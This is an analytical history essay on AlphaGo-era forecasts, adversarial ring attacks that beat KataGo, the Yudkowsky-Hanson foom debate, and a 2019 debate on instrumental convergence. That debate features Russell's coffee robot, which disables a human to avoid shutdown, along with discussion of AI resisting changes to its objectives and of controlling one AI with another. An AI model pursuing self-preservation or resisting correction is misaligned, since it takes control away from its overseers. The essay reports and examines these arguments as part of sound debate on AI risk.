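Yudkowsky was right about the bugs, and more so than his original essay would have led anyone to expect. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could also use KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would respond. Training the program took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

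The attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Against KataGo, it gets the program to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often its estimate drops only one move before the capture. Yudkowsky saw the same kind of sudden turn in the match against Lee, except that it happened to Lee rather than to the program.

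More search helps KataGo but doesn't stop the attack. Search in these programs is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human. At 10 million, a move takes more than an hour on good home hardware, and the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the team then learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. On a public server, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

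KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One put the program through nine rounds of attack and repair. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old type caused the weakness. New attackers defeated all three defences.

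| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
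| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Most successful attacks were still variations on the ring, which to a human look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

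In the March post, Yudkowsky wrote that a program would fail to be instrumentally efficient if someone could forecast a systematic difference between its next move and the move that leads to a win. Anyone who has read about the ring attack can now make such a forecast about KataGo. An amateur who thinks KataGo is making a mistake when facing that attack is correct, and it would be foolish to answer "ha ha", though Yudkowsky's advice is still good in ordinary positions.

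The evidence also undermines the critic's inference from game 4. KataGo loses nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat, so a loss by itself doesn't show that a program's general lead is small. This doesn't mean that Lee found such a flaw, and he lost the next game.

The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* went further and argued that a program which strong humans can beat isn't superhuman. That dispute is mostly about the word "superhuman". KataGo is superhuman unless its opponent knows the trick, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by the Kasparov Window. The window has lasted longer than most people would have guessed in 2016. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of such programs. It also mentioned ELF OpenGo's trouble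 with ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn early.

Imperfect play alone, however, doesn't count against Yudkowsky, who had said that AlphaGo was imperfect. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position. It studies Connect Four and Chomp, where a solver can check each move exactly, and a program of AlphaZero's type can win most of its games there and still miss moves that perfect play requires. A program can still be efficient relative to humans if only an exact solver can find its flaws, but not if a person can learn to exploit them. Yudkowsky's claim about chess also stands for now, because Wang and colleagues attacked only Go programs and said that these might be unusually vulnerable.

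### The next sign

The jump in programming that Yudkowsky named in January has largely happened. In 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the top programming contest for universities, while the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). 404 Media described hobbyists using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years (*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*, 2026).

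It is harder to say whether this came as the discontinuous jump Yudkowsky had in mind. He gave no date or measure, and the ability grew over several years and many models, with no single result as clear as AlphaGo's 5-0 win over Fan Hui. The systems that did it also learned mainly by predicting text, which neither he nor his critics were discussing in January 2016. But he had explicitly declined to bet on AlphaGo's method. He claimed that neural networks had captured something basic, and the critic who said this argument proved too much had given learning from a single example as something they couldn't do. Language models now do this routinely. The critic may still have been right that a win at Go was weak evidence for Yudkowsky's claim.

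### The copies

The earliest surviving copy of the January post is a comment on Hubski, a small discussion site, from about 28 January 2016. The commenter, whose account now appears only as "user-inactivated", said this was huge news and pasted in Yudkowsky's text, from the opening question about signs to the jibe about 2050, so the first replies on Hubski were to the whole argument. One person there called AlphaGo a cool technique for searching a large space of possibilities, but not nearly as profound as Yudkowsky thought.

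LessWrong's readers saw less of Yudkowsky's argument. When somebody in the forum's thread asked *How big a deal is this?*, another user replied that Yudkowsky thought it was a big deal, and a third posted a one-paragraph "key quote" about human intelligence not being that complicated. Directly below it came the objection that the argument would have worked equally well for chess. Yudkowsky had answered this by explaining why Go differs from chess, but nobody had copied that part. The full text was hard enough to find that people went looking for it again in 2021.

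The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, republished the March post on its website as a guest post on 15 March, the day of the fifth game.

| Copy | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Hubski comment, about 28 January | The text of the January post | The Facebook comments |
| LessWrong thread, soon after the announcement | One paragraph of the January post | The contrast with Deep Blue, the reasoning about Go, the next sign, the ending and the Facebook comments |
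| Future of Life Institute, 15 March | The March post, with the author's note and the addendum on game 4 | The Facebook comments |

The institute's page gave the essay a title, a date and an address that anyone could open, regardless of Yudkowsky's Facebook settings. According to its introductory line, the piece originally appeared on his Facebook page, but a notice at the bottom says that it was first published on the institute's own site. The page includes the note and the addendum, so the correction appears alongside the confident version.

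The institute's page includes Yudkowsky's account of what Hanson got wrong in 2008 but not Hanson's side. The two argued on Facebook about the post, and Hanson later summarised his position on his blog.

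## The search in 2021 for what had been said in 2016

In late 2021 LessWrong published the transcript of a long argument about how AI would progress. Yudkowsky had argued on Discord that September with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy. They kept returning to AlphaGo, and readers started checking what people had expected of the program in 2016.

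Christiano thought AI would improve along fairly smooth trends. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it doubled in one, so people would see the change coming. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it crossed some threshold, after which it would improve very fast. Christiano summarised the disagreement by saying that he expected AI to be like computers, aeroplanes or solar panels, while Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons.

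Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo as an example of something that had surprised people who reason as Christiano does. Christiano replied that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and that he would expect a jump in a field like Go, where few people had worked. He first estimated that DeepMind's later Go programs were five or six years ahead of the trend. After reworking the figures he settled on about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". So Yudkowsky had a point about the size of the jump. It is less clear whether the jump is much evidence about AI as a whole, since far more people and money were going into AI by 2021 than had ever gone into Go.

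Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano was on the record back then as arguing that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano said he would look through his old LessWrong comments for mentions of Go.

### What the forecasters had said

During the chat Yudkowsky said that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed at the time. He added that he became nervous in the final days and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet on the match.

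Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a question on a public forecasting site, opened on 2 February, six days after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. A commenter looked it up and found that the crowd's estimate was 65% on 8 March, the day before the first game, and had been fairly stable for a month. A similar question on another site was at 64%. The commenter flagged Yudkowsky's statement as false and noted that a good part of his argument depended on AlphaGo having been a surprise.

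The difference between 20% and 65% is large. A common way to penalise a probability forecast is to square its distance from what happened. AlphaGo won, so a forecast of 65% gets a penalty of 0.35 squared, or about 0.12, and a forecast of 20% gets 0.8 squared, or 0.64. A forecast of 50% would get 0.25. If the forecasters were at 65%, they did reasonably well, and Yudkowsky would have done better to listen to them.

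Other commenters then found an older question that better supported Yudkowsky. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December, five weeks before the Fan Hui news. The commenters said its estimate rose from about 20% before the news to about 90% after it. Metaculus lists a final estimate of 90%, from 131 forecasters. One commenter argued that this jump was what mattered for Yudkowsky's argument, even if Yudkowsky had misremembered its date.

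The Lee match can't have caused the jump, because the question closed on 1 March, eight days before Lee's first game. The question was also easier to satisfy than whether AlphaGo would beat Lee, since a win over any ranked professional would count. But it covered only one year, and as someone in the thread pointed out, a person could think a breakthrough was close and still doubt that it would come in 2016.

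A commenter quoted better evidence that AlphaGo came early, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that at the current rate of improvement Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, which Rémi Coulom had also guessed. One writer on AI said after the Fan Hui match that they and others had disputed Coulom's guess on Twitter as too pessimistic well before the announcement, and that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously. Christiano thought AlphaGo had been easy to predict after an earlier paper on neural networks for Go.

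The Lee match changed people's minds too, though by less. The final crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open was 98%, but the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo was already leading 2-0. A reader who opens the page today could easily and mistakenly conclude that the crowd had been almost certain all along.

Go players had been more surprised by the Fan Hui result and less worried about the Lee match. According to the Daily Herald's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016), a vice president of the Korean Go association called the Fan Hui result "truly shocking". Lee expected to win because he thought the program hadn't had enough time to improve, but he said that in a year or two the outcome would be hard to guess.

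### Yudkowsky's defence of the 20%

Yudkowsky replied that he would be surprised if his memory were that bad, since he had bet his own money on the match and advised others to bet too. He pointed out that anyone could forecast on either site, whereas he had been talking about superforecasters. As an example, he linked to a Good Judgment Open comment that he thought he might have read at the time, though he said this memory could be false.

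That commenter gave Lee a 65% to 75% chance of winning all five games, which leaves AlphaGo at most a 35% chance of winning any. The commenter also described their recent scores as awful and advised another user not to change a forecast because of this one.

There is a stronger example elsewhere on Good Judgment Open. In early February a superforecaster put AlphaGo's chance of beating Lee at 8%, while others put it at 60% or more. Another user, WJK, wanted to know how seriously to take the 8% and proposed testing it with a bet that would pay $2 if Lee won and cost $3 if AlphaGo did. Anyone who put AlphaGo's chance below 40% would expect to make money on the bet, and at 8% the expected gain would be $1.60. The superforecaster agreed that such a bet would be a "no-brainer" but wouldn't take it, explaining that the site was technically a game and that part of the 8% was "playing the game".

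Yudkowsky's memory was partly right. At least one superforecaster was far below the crowd, and he may well have read people like that. Nobody in the exchange produced an average for superforecasters as a group, so his claim about them remains unproven. The commenter who had flagged the claim softened a little, adding that a fair number of people on Metaculus had said 20%, but that over 80% of the forecasters had gone higher. The 8% forecast also shows that even a forecast recorded with an exact date and number may not be quite what the person believed.

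### The two Facebook posts

A commenter posted the text of two things Yudkowsky had written on Facebook in 2016, which the commenter said had helped them understand his perspective. One was his January post on the Fan Hui result, and the other was from 14 September, six months after the Lee match.

Training a neural network means making a huge number of small automatic adjustments to it, usually on graphics chips (GPUs), until its output improves. In the two-sentence September passage, Yudkowsky found it amazing that the resulting networks worked at all, and terrifying that people could use so much GPU power that their training methods worked. AlphaGo's existence still astonished him, and he compared it to watching "a trillion spiders with the intelligence of earthworms" spend 100,000 years building nuclear weapons out of tissue paper.

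He didn't explain the comparison. Presumably the spiders are the individual steps of training, each of them stupid, and the tissue paper is the network. If that is what he meant, the post helps explain why he expected jumps. When methods this wasteful can produce AlphaGo, a better method might suddenly get far more out of the same chips. Christiano could just as easily conclude that if crude methods work once people add enough computing power, progress depends on spending, which tends to grow fairly predictably.

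The January post was more useful in the dispute over dates. Yudkowsky had said in the chat that most of his surprise came from AlphaGo's win over the first professional, whose name he had forgotten, and relatively little from the match with Lee. The post supports him on this, since it is dated 27 January and he had plainly just had a shock when he wrote it. It gives no probability for the Lee match, so it doesn't help with the 20%.

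Finding the posts probably took a good memory or a lot of scrolling, because programs couldn't easily extract text from Facebook. The posts are now in a LessWrong comment, so anyone can find them with a search engine. As with the earlier copies, the discussion under them stayed on Facebook.

### Dates and wording

Christiano was frustrated by this line of argument. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano, and Christiano answered that Yudkowsky should then be happy to bet against him on almost any topic. Yudkowsky mostly declined, saying he didn't know much about the years before AI became dangerous. That left them arguing about past forecasts, for which forecasters earn or lose credit only if other people can check what they predicted and when.

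Yudkowsky and Christiano had shown how well checking the original text can work a little earlier, when they disagreed about a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Yudkowsky remembered Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as predicting human-level AI for about 2010 or 2012, and Christiano thought it was about 2030. Twelve minutes later, Yudkowsky had found the passage online. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030, so each of them had remembered half of the sentence. They now agreed on what Moravec wrote, though they still disagreed about which half was the real forecast.

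Another mistake was Cotra's claim that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above two thirds, which she had inferred from his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan had paid him $100, and Yudkowsky would pay back $200 if the world was still there. Each was therefore risking $100, which is an even bet. Cotra acknowledged that the unusual format had misled her.

Some of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 was much easier to check than his Facebook posts. On 30 March, two weeks after the Lee match, he commented on a post on the economics site Econlib (2016), and the comment is still there with his name and the date. He wrote that if people asked him for a specific year, he would say that he didn't know and that nobody else had good knowledge either. He gave the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who said useful nuclear energy was 50 years away and then oversaw the first reactor two years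 later. Someone who had read only the January post, with its talk of short timelines, might well assume that Yudkowsky had a year in mind.

Even a dated prediction can be hard to score if its wording is loose. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked predictions that researchers had made in a written questionnaire, and people still disagreed over the results. Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts thought that AI had not met the milestones for sorting very large lists and writing good Python code, because the questions required a certain type of neural network to do these tasks in a certain way. After a reader sent him sources, Levermore changed his mind about two other milestones, which slightly weakened his conclusion.

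Christiano made a similar forecast in the comments on the 2021 transcript. He wrote that existing methods would not reach human level in tasks such as proving theorems within five years, and that there would only be "crappy versions". AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so he looks wrong, though he could reply that his original comment specified known training methods with nothing clever added. Yudkowsky guessed that a network the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, should be able to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, but he refused to say when, which makes his guess harder to score.

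Cotra suggested recording their predictions in a spreadsheet, because Discord transcripts are annoying to read. Yudkowsky thought this would be so much work that it wouldn't happen. Facebook involves the same tradeoff. People write down more of their half-formed expectations where it takes no effort, but those places usually preserve them poorly.

### How much the missing record mattered

People found the Facebook posts when they wanted them, while plenty of predictions on open forums go unread. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a thread on a forum for Go players, contains forecasts that members made before the match. One member voted for Lee to win 4-1 but thought that five more months of training might close the gap. A strong British amateur was impressed by how much the program had improved during 2015, though he expected diminishing returns. The thread is good evidence of what keen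 players thought at the time, but the commenters on LessWrong don't seem to have used it. They relied mainly on the two forecasting sites, which routinely record a date, a precise question and a number. Posting on LessWrong instead of Facebook wouldn't have given Yudkowsky's predictions that form unless he had chosen to write them that way.

When a writer's old statements are easy to look up, critics can use them against the writer. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* drew on old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and concluded that Yudkowsky had held a series of dramatic and overconfident beliefs about technology. For example, it said he had once given his own team a substantial chance of building advanced AI before 2010. A defender objected to using such early material, and quoted a notice on Yudkowsky's website telling readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier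 as the work of a different person. Another thought that singling him out for being unusually candid would discourage other people from saying what they think.

The critic's list of places did not include Facebook. Yudkowsky's views from the mid-2010s have probably had less scrutiny than the ones he published in his twenties, so he has escaped some blame and missed some credit.

People on LessWrong have continued to argue about what Yudkowsky used to believe. In one later exchange, over whether he had said that neural networks wouldn't work, one user told another to quote the passage that supposedly showed it. The first user understood Yudkowsky to have doubted that deep learning would get from successes like AlphaGo all the way to human-level AI, and to have thought that neural networks might work someday but would be unsafe. The September post fits that account, since he was clearly astonished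 that the networks worked, but it doesn't show how far he expected them to go.

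## Debates with critics that were copied to public sites

Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky on Facebook more than once, but the public copies of Yudkowsky's posts did not include Hanson's comments, so in October 2017 Hanson wrote out his answer again on LessWrong. Two years later, some of the best-known people in AI argued about AI risk on Facebook, and this time a reader copied both sides.

### AlphaGo Zero

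DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, on 18 October 2017, according to *Truth From Zero?* (2017). Hanson wrote that he had replied to a Facebook post Yudkowsky made about it on 17 October. That date must be slightly off, since the program wasn't public until the next day, but there is little reason to doubt the rest. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris a few months later that he had been making this argument on Facebook. MIRI published a lightly edited copy of the post on 20 October, and the post appeared on LessWrong on 21 October.

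AlphaGo Zero used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and it started out playing at random. Before each move, the network guided a tree search. The search usually found better moves than the network would pick by itself, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search results and to predict who would win. The improved network then made the next round of searching better. After three days of playing itself, the program was better than any human. Yudkowsky compared this training method to capability amplification, Paul Christiano's idea of training a system to imitate a slower but more capable process built out of that same system.

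Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's performance as evidence for local capability gain. ("Foom" is the rationalists' word for an AI gaining ability extremely fast.) As he remembered their 2008 debate, Hanson had doubted that a system's basic design mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each field. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go tactics that people had spent centuries working out and teaching to children, yet it played better than the versions that had used them.

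Yudkowsky also thought, as he had in his March 2016 essay, that DeepMind had pulled ahead without the trade in components that Hanson expected. He wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's skill at using published ideas. The success of KataGo and other open-source programs later weakened this point.

Yudkowsky's last argument was about speed. In two years, Go programs had gone from being nowhere near able to beat a professional to being so strong that DeepMind had lost interest in human opponents. Meyer (2017), in *Google’s New AlphaGo Breakthrough Could Take Algorithms Where No Humans Have Gone*, reported that AlphaGo had stopped playing people in May. In 2008 Yudkowsky had mostly argued that progress would become very fast once an AI could improve itself. Now progress had been similarly fast without self-improvement, just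 because people had simplified and improved the design.

Yudkowsky expected Hanson to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate all its own experience, while the real world contains many facts that take a long time to learn. Yudkowsky answered that humans had still needed centuries to learn Go. If the safety of the world now depended on those facts being slow to learn, he wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

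A reader of the LessWrong copy compared AlphaGo Zero with humans by estimating how many games each had played. The reader assumed that 120 million people had each played two games a day for 60 years, for a total of about 5 trillion games. AlphaGo Zero had played 5 million, which would make it about a million times more efficient than humanity. But on the same assumptions, one person plays only about 44,000 games in a lifetime, roughly a hundredth of what the program needed. Another reader doubted that counting games made sense, because serious players also learn a great deal from solving Go problems and going over games together.

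Yudkowsky also wrote in the post that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. This supports what he said in 2021 about his surprise and his bet, but not his claim about the superforecasters.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson posted his answer on LessWrong on 22 October. He agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He thought AI progress averaged over all those tasks had been slow, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

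He wrote that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms put long lists in order, and linear regression makes predictions people can't match by fitting a straight line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive new tool of this kind. But he argued that programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, that their main difficulty is managing the complexity, and that the architecture of such systems matters less than a mass of detail. He therefore saw the discovery of one more tool as very little evidence about whether a few tools would ever be enough.

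One reader objected that Hanson was treating a result in Yudkowsky's favour as no evidence at all. He replied by comparing it to terrorism. A big attack is technically evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every day without one is slight evidence that they aren't, and even at a constant rate a big attack will happen now and then. Someone who revises their opinion only on the bad days will become steadily more alarmed whatever the trend is. This is a good reason not to make too much of AlphaGo Zero. The argument is weaker if big results keep coming, and Hanson accepted that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

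Yudkowsky complained to Harris that he didn't know what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias in March 2018 by proposing a test using citations. If each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the spread of the results is nearly the same in most fields. For example, a paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 3. Hanson would expect machine learning citations to be unusually concentrated in a few papers if the field advanced in unusually big jumps, but he predicted that they weren't.

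He soon added a possible weakness, which was that citations might depend only on how a discovery ranks within its field, in which case their spread would look the same however large the biggest discovery was. Hanson thought this unlikely. A reader raised the case of the first nuclear bomb, where many separate improvements added nothing to the explosive yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Citations to the papers behind such a project could be spread quite evenly and still give no warning of the jump.

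Readers went on testing the argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's LessWrong copy. In October 2017 one wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried the method on chess, and another suspected that neural networks were of no use there. In December the first reader shared the paper in which DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, after a day of training. The sceptic wasn't quite persuaded, because a rough calculation showed that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power. Stockfish might have made up the difference with that much power, if it had been able to use it.

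In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, wrote there that much of the post also applied to GPT-3. A simple, standard design with a huge amount of computing power had beaten many kinds of specialised programs without extra training for each task. A year later he estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of everyone else. GPT-3's success supports Yudkowsky on simplicity, and it was far broader than a Go program, but other developers closed the gap, which is closer to what Hanson expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later reviewed the incidental predictions both men had made in their original debate and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better.

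Peter McCluskey, another reader of the LessWrong copy, had moved towards Hanson's view for a different reason. Yudkowsky had long argued that humans have a better mental architecture than chimpanzees, whereas Hanson thought the main change was that humans could pass on culture. McCluskey cited research in which three-year-old children did slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most tests and beat them only at learning from others. He asked why a big advantage in general intelligence would be so hard to see at that age. The slow growth of human brains could partly explain this, but not why social learning comes first.

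On LessWrong, the last two paragraphs of Yudkowsky's post begin with the word "Added". In them, he concedes that AlphaGo isn't a general AI and explains why he thinks it is still evidence. He may have written them in response to objections on Facebook. MIRI removed the label from its copy, so readers there can't tell that the concession came later. MIRI's editors also added a link to Hanson's reply, and MIRI's November newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute (2017) republished, pointed readers to both sides.

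The 2008 debate is much better preserved than the 2017 one. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a free book from MIRI, collects Hanson's and Yudkowsky's blog posts. For 2017, readers have Yudkowsky's post and an answer Hanson wrote several days into the argument, so they can't see how the two first responded to each other.

### The coffee robot

In late September 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, linked on his Facebook page to a Scientific American article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that people worried about AI had a different argument. They argued that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it could make no money once it was off,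 and would seek power because power would help it make more.

Olds was describing *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as staying switched on or controlling resources. These means are "instrumental" because an agent wants them only as a way to get something else.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, then gave an example using a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model that specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards. In Russell's example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

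Suppose the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off before it gets the coffee. The robot succeeds 99% of the time if it goes straight for the coffee, and every time if it presses the button first. Only coffee counts, so the best plan is to press the button, even if the chance were one in a million, as long as pressing it has no downside for the robot. Nobody has given the robot hatred, a love of power or a survival instinct. Russell said the point couldn't be answered because it was a simple mathematical observation.

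Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond. LeCun gave five reasons not to worry. First, once the coffee arrives, the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself, so people can turn it off. Second, only somebody unbelievably stupid would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Third, competent designers would make sure they could add new terms to the objective when it caused unforeseen trouble. Fourth, any machine can be attacked physically, and a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. Fifth, a second machine built solely to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

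A safeguard works in Russell's example. If the robot loses 2% of the coffee's reward for pressing the button, pressing is worth 0.98 and going straight is worth 0.99, so the robot leaves the human alone. But the designer has to know about the button to add this penalty. Richard Mallah, who sided with Russell, said there were too many such caveats to add each one to an objective, and that companies would be under pressure to sell AI before it was safe enough.

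LeCun's idea of a second machine to police the first also depends on a favourable assumption. A LessWrong reader later asked what resource people would still have for the second machine that they hadn't already put into the first. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that armed defenders could also have badly designed objectives. LeCun replied that the defenders would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

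### Zador's objection and the argument about Facebook

Zador denied that switching off the human was the best plan. Unless the robot were all-powerful, killing people would be risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the same example, if pressing the button carries a 5% chance that somebody stops the robot, the robot has a 95% chance of fetching the coffee if it presses the button and a 99% chance if it goes straight for the coffee, so it should go straight for the coffee.

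Russell asked sarcastically whether 2+2 was no longer 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He had described a particular model in which pressing the button was optimal. Zador answered that a better analogy was finding two numbers that add up to 4, where 642 and -638 are a solution but not a natural or likely one. He thought people focused on killing because humans so often resort to it.

Zador was right that an example can be valid without being typical, and Russell's joke didn't address that. But one of Zador's own suggestions supported Russell's argument. Zador said an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives to killing, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell pointed out that people are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Protecting the switch this way is a fairly clear case of instrumental convergence, even though nobody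 is killed.

LeCun thought that instrumental drives were much weaker than built-in ones, and asked why orangutans, which live mostly alone, don't try to dominate each other. A commenter on LessWrong replied that male orangutans do fight and sometimes kill. Another accepted that some intelligent animals seek little power, but thought this showed only that such minds are possible, not that engineers would build one.

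Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, agreed that it would be easy to build a dangerous coffee robot and asked why anybody would. Russell said people built machines with the wrong objectives all the time, such as social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook's system wasn't very intelligent but reached billions of people for hours a day, and the company had given it the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable because the company had dealt with the bad side effects once they appeared.

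Near the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when something goes wrong. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective couldn't be changed. Russell's robot is directly relevant to that risk. If people changed its objective from fetching coffee to fetching tea, it would fetch no coffee, so it has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent being switched off.

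Bengio told LeCun that future AI might be able to foil attempts to set its objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI to set those objectives, and compared this to a pair of networks in which one learns to detect the other's fakes. Bengio replied that such detectors are known to be biased, and that training against a fixed one doesn't work. He also worried that as machines and companies became more powerful, their mistakes would do more damage and leave less time for corrections. He liked Russell's proposal to make AI uncertain about what people want, so that it avoids actions that might do harm.

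LeCun's main reason for delay was that nobody yet knew how to build an autonomous machine that could find new strategies for achieving an objective in the real world. Researchers trained existing systems in advance, and the systems then did their task without pursuing anything. He thought that until somebody had the beginnings of a design, they were arguing about "the sex of angels". Russell replied that one can foresee trouble from a machine that gets better at pursuing a fixed objective, even without knowing how it will do so. This part of LeCun's case is weaker now that AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves.

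Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not because human survival was at stake. The figure was Bengio's, and LeCun never gave a probability. One LessWrong reader complained that "unlikely" could mean 20%, which would make even LeCun's opinion alarming.

### The copy and its readers

Ben Pace, a member of LessWrong's team, published the discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, both to create a good historical archive and to encourage further discussion. He reproduced LeCun's post and two comment threads under it with everyone's names, but left out the times of the comments. He also fixed some typos, improved the formatting, and offered to make changes for anyone he had quoted. A reader soon pointed to another of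 LeCun's Facebook posts, where Zador had continued arguing with MIRI's Rob Bensinger, an exchange missing from Pace's copy. The French blog Parlons Futur also copied the thread and added an explanation of Markov decision processes.

Pace's page lists more than 30 later posts and comments that link to it, from October 2019 to January 2023. Their subjects include Russell's book, OpenAI's effect on AI risk, and why many AI researchers aren't worried. One researcher found the thread through the copy and went back to Facebook to offer Bengio a paper on how AI systems can fail when they interact.

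The most substantial work connected to the thread was Alex Turner's attempt to prove a version of instrumental convergence, which he had begun before the thread, in the summer of 2019. He wished he had finished in time to show the participants. He published *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that December. Turner thought the participants should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the environment and the objectives an AI might have. For example, suppose a robot can end up in any of ten final states, one of which is being switched off. If its designers assigned rewards to the states at random, staying on would be best nine times out of ten.

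This argument addresses Zador's objection because it is about typical objectives instead of a single example. LeCun could still reply that designers don't choose objectives at random.

LessWrong's readers disagreed about the quality of the debate. Turner called it historically important but very confused, and thought it would mislead newcomers. Others valued it as a record of how prominent researchers reasoned about AI risk. One of them called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have come across the debate without the copy. At one point, the format left LeCun unable to tell whether Russell was answering him or Zador.

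### Whether it could have happened on LessWrong

LeCun and Russell probably wouldn't have had this argument on LessWrong. LeCun had already debated another researcher, Ali Rahimi, on Facebook about the role of theory in machine learning. In 2019 he worked for Facebook and was defending his own article on his own page, where Russell, Bengio and Zador could join with accounts they already had. Posting on the Alignment Forum required membership, which took a day or so to confirm. None of the main participants seems to have joined the discussion of their debate under Pace's copy.

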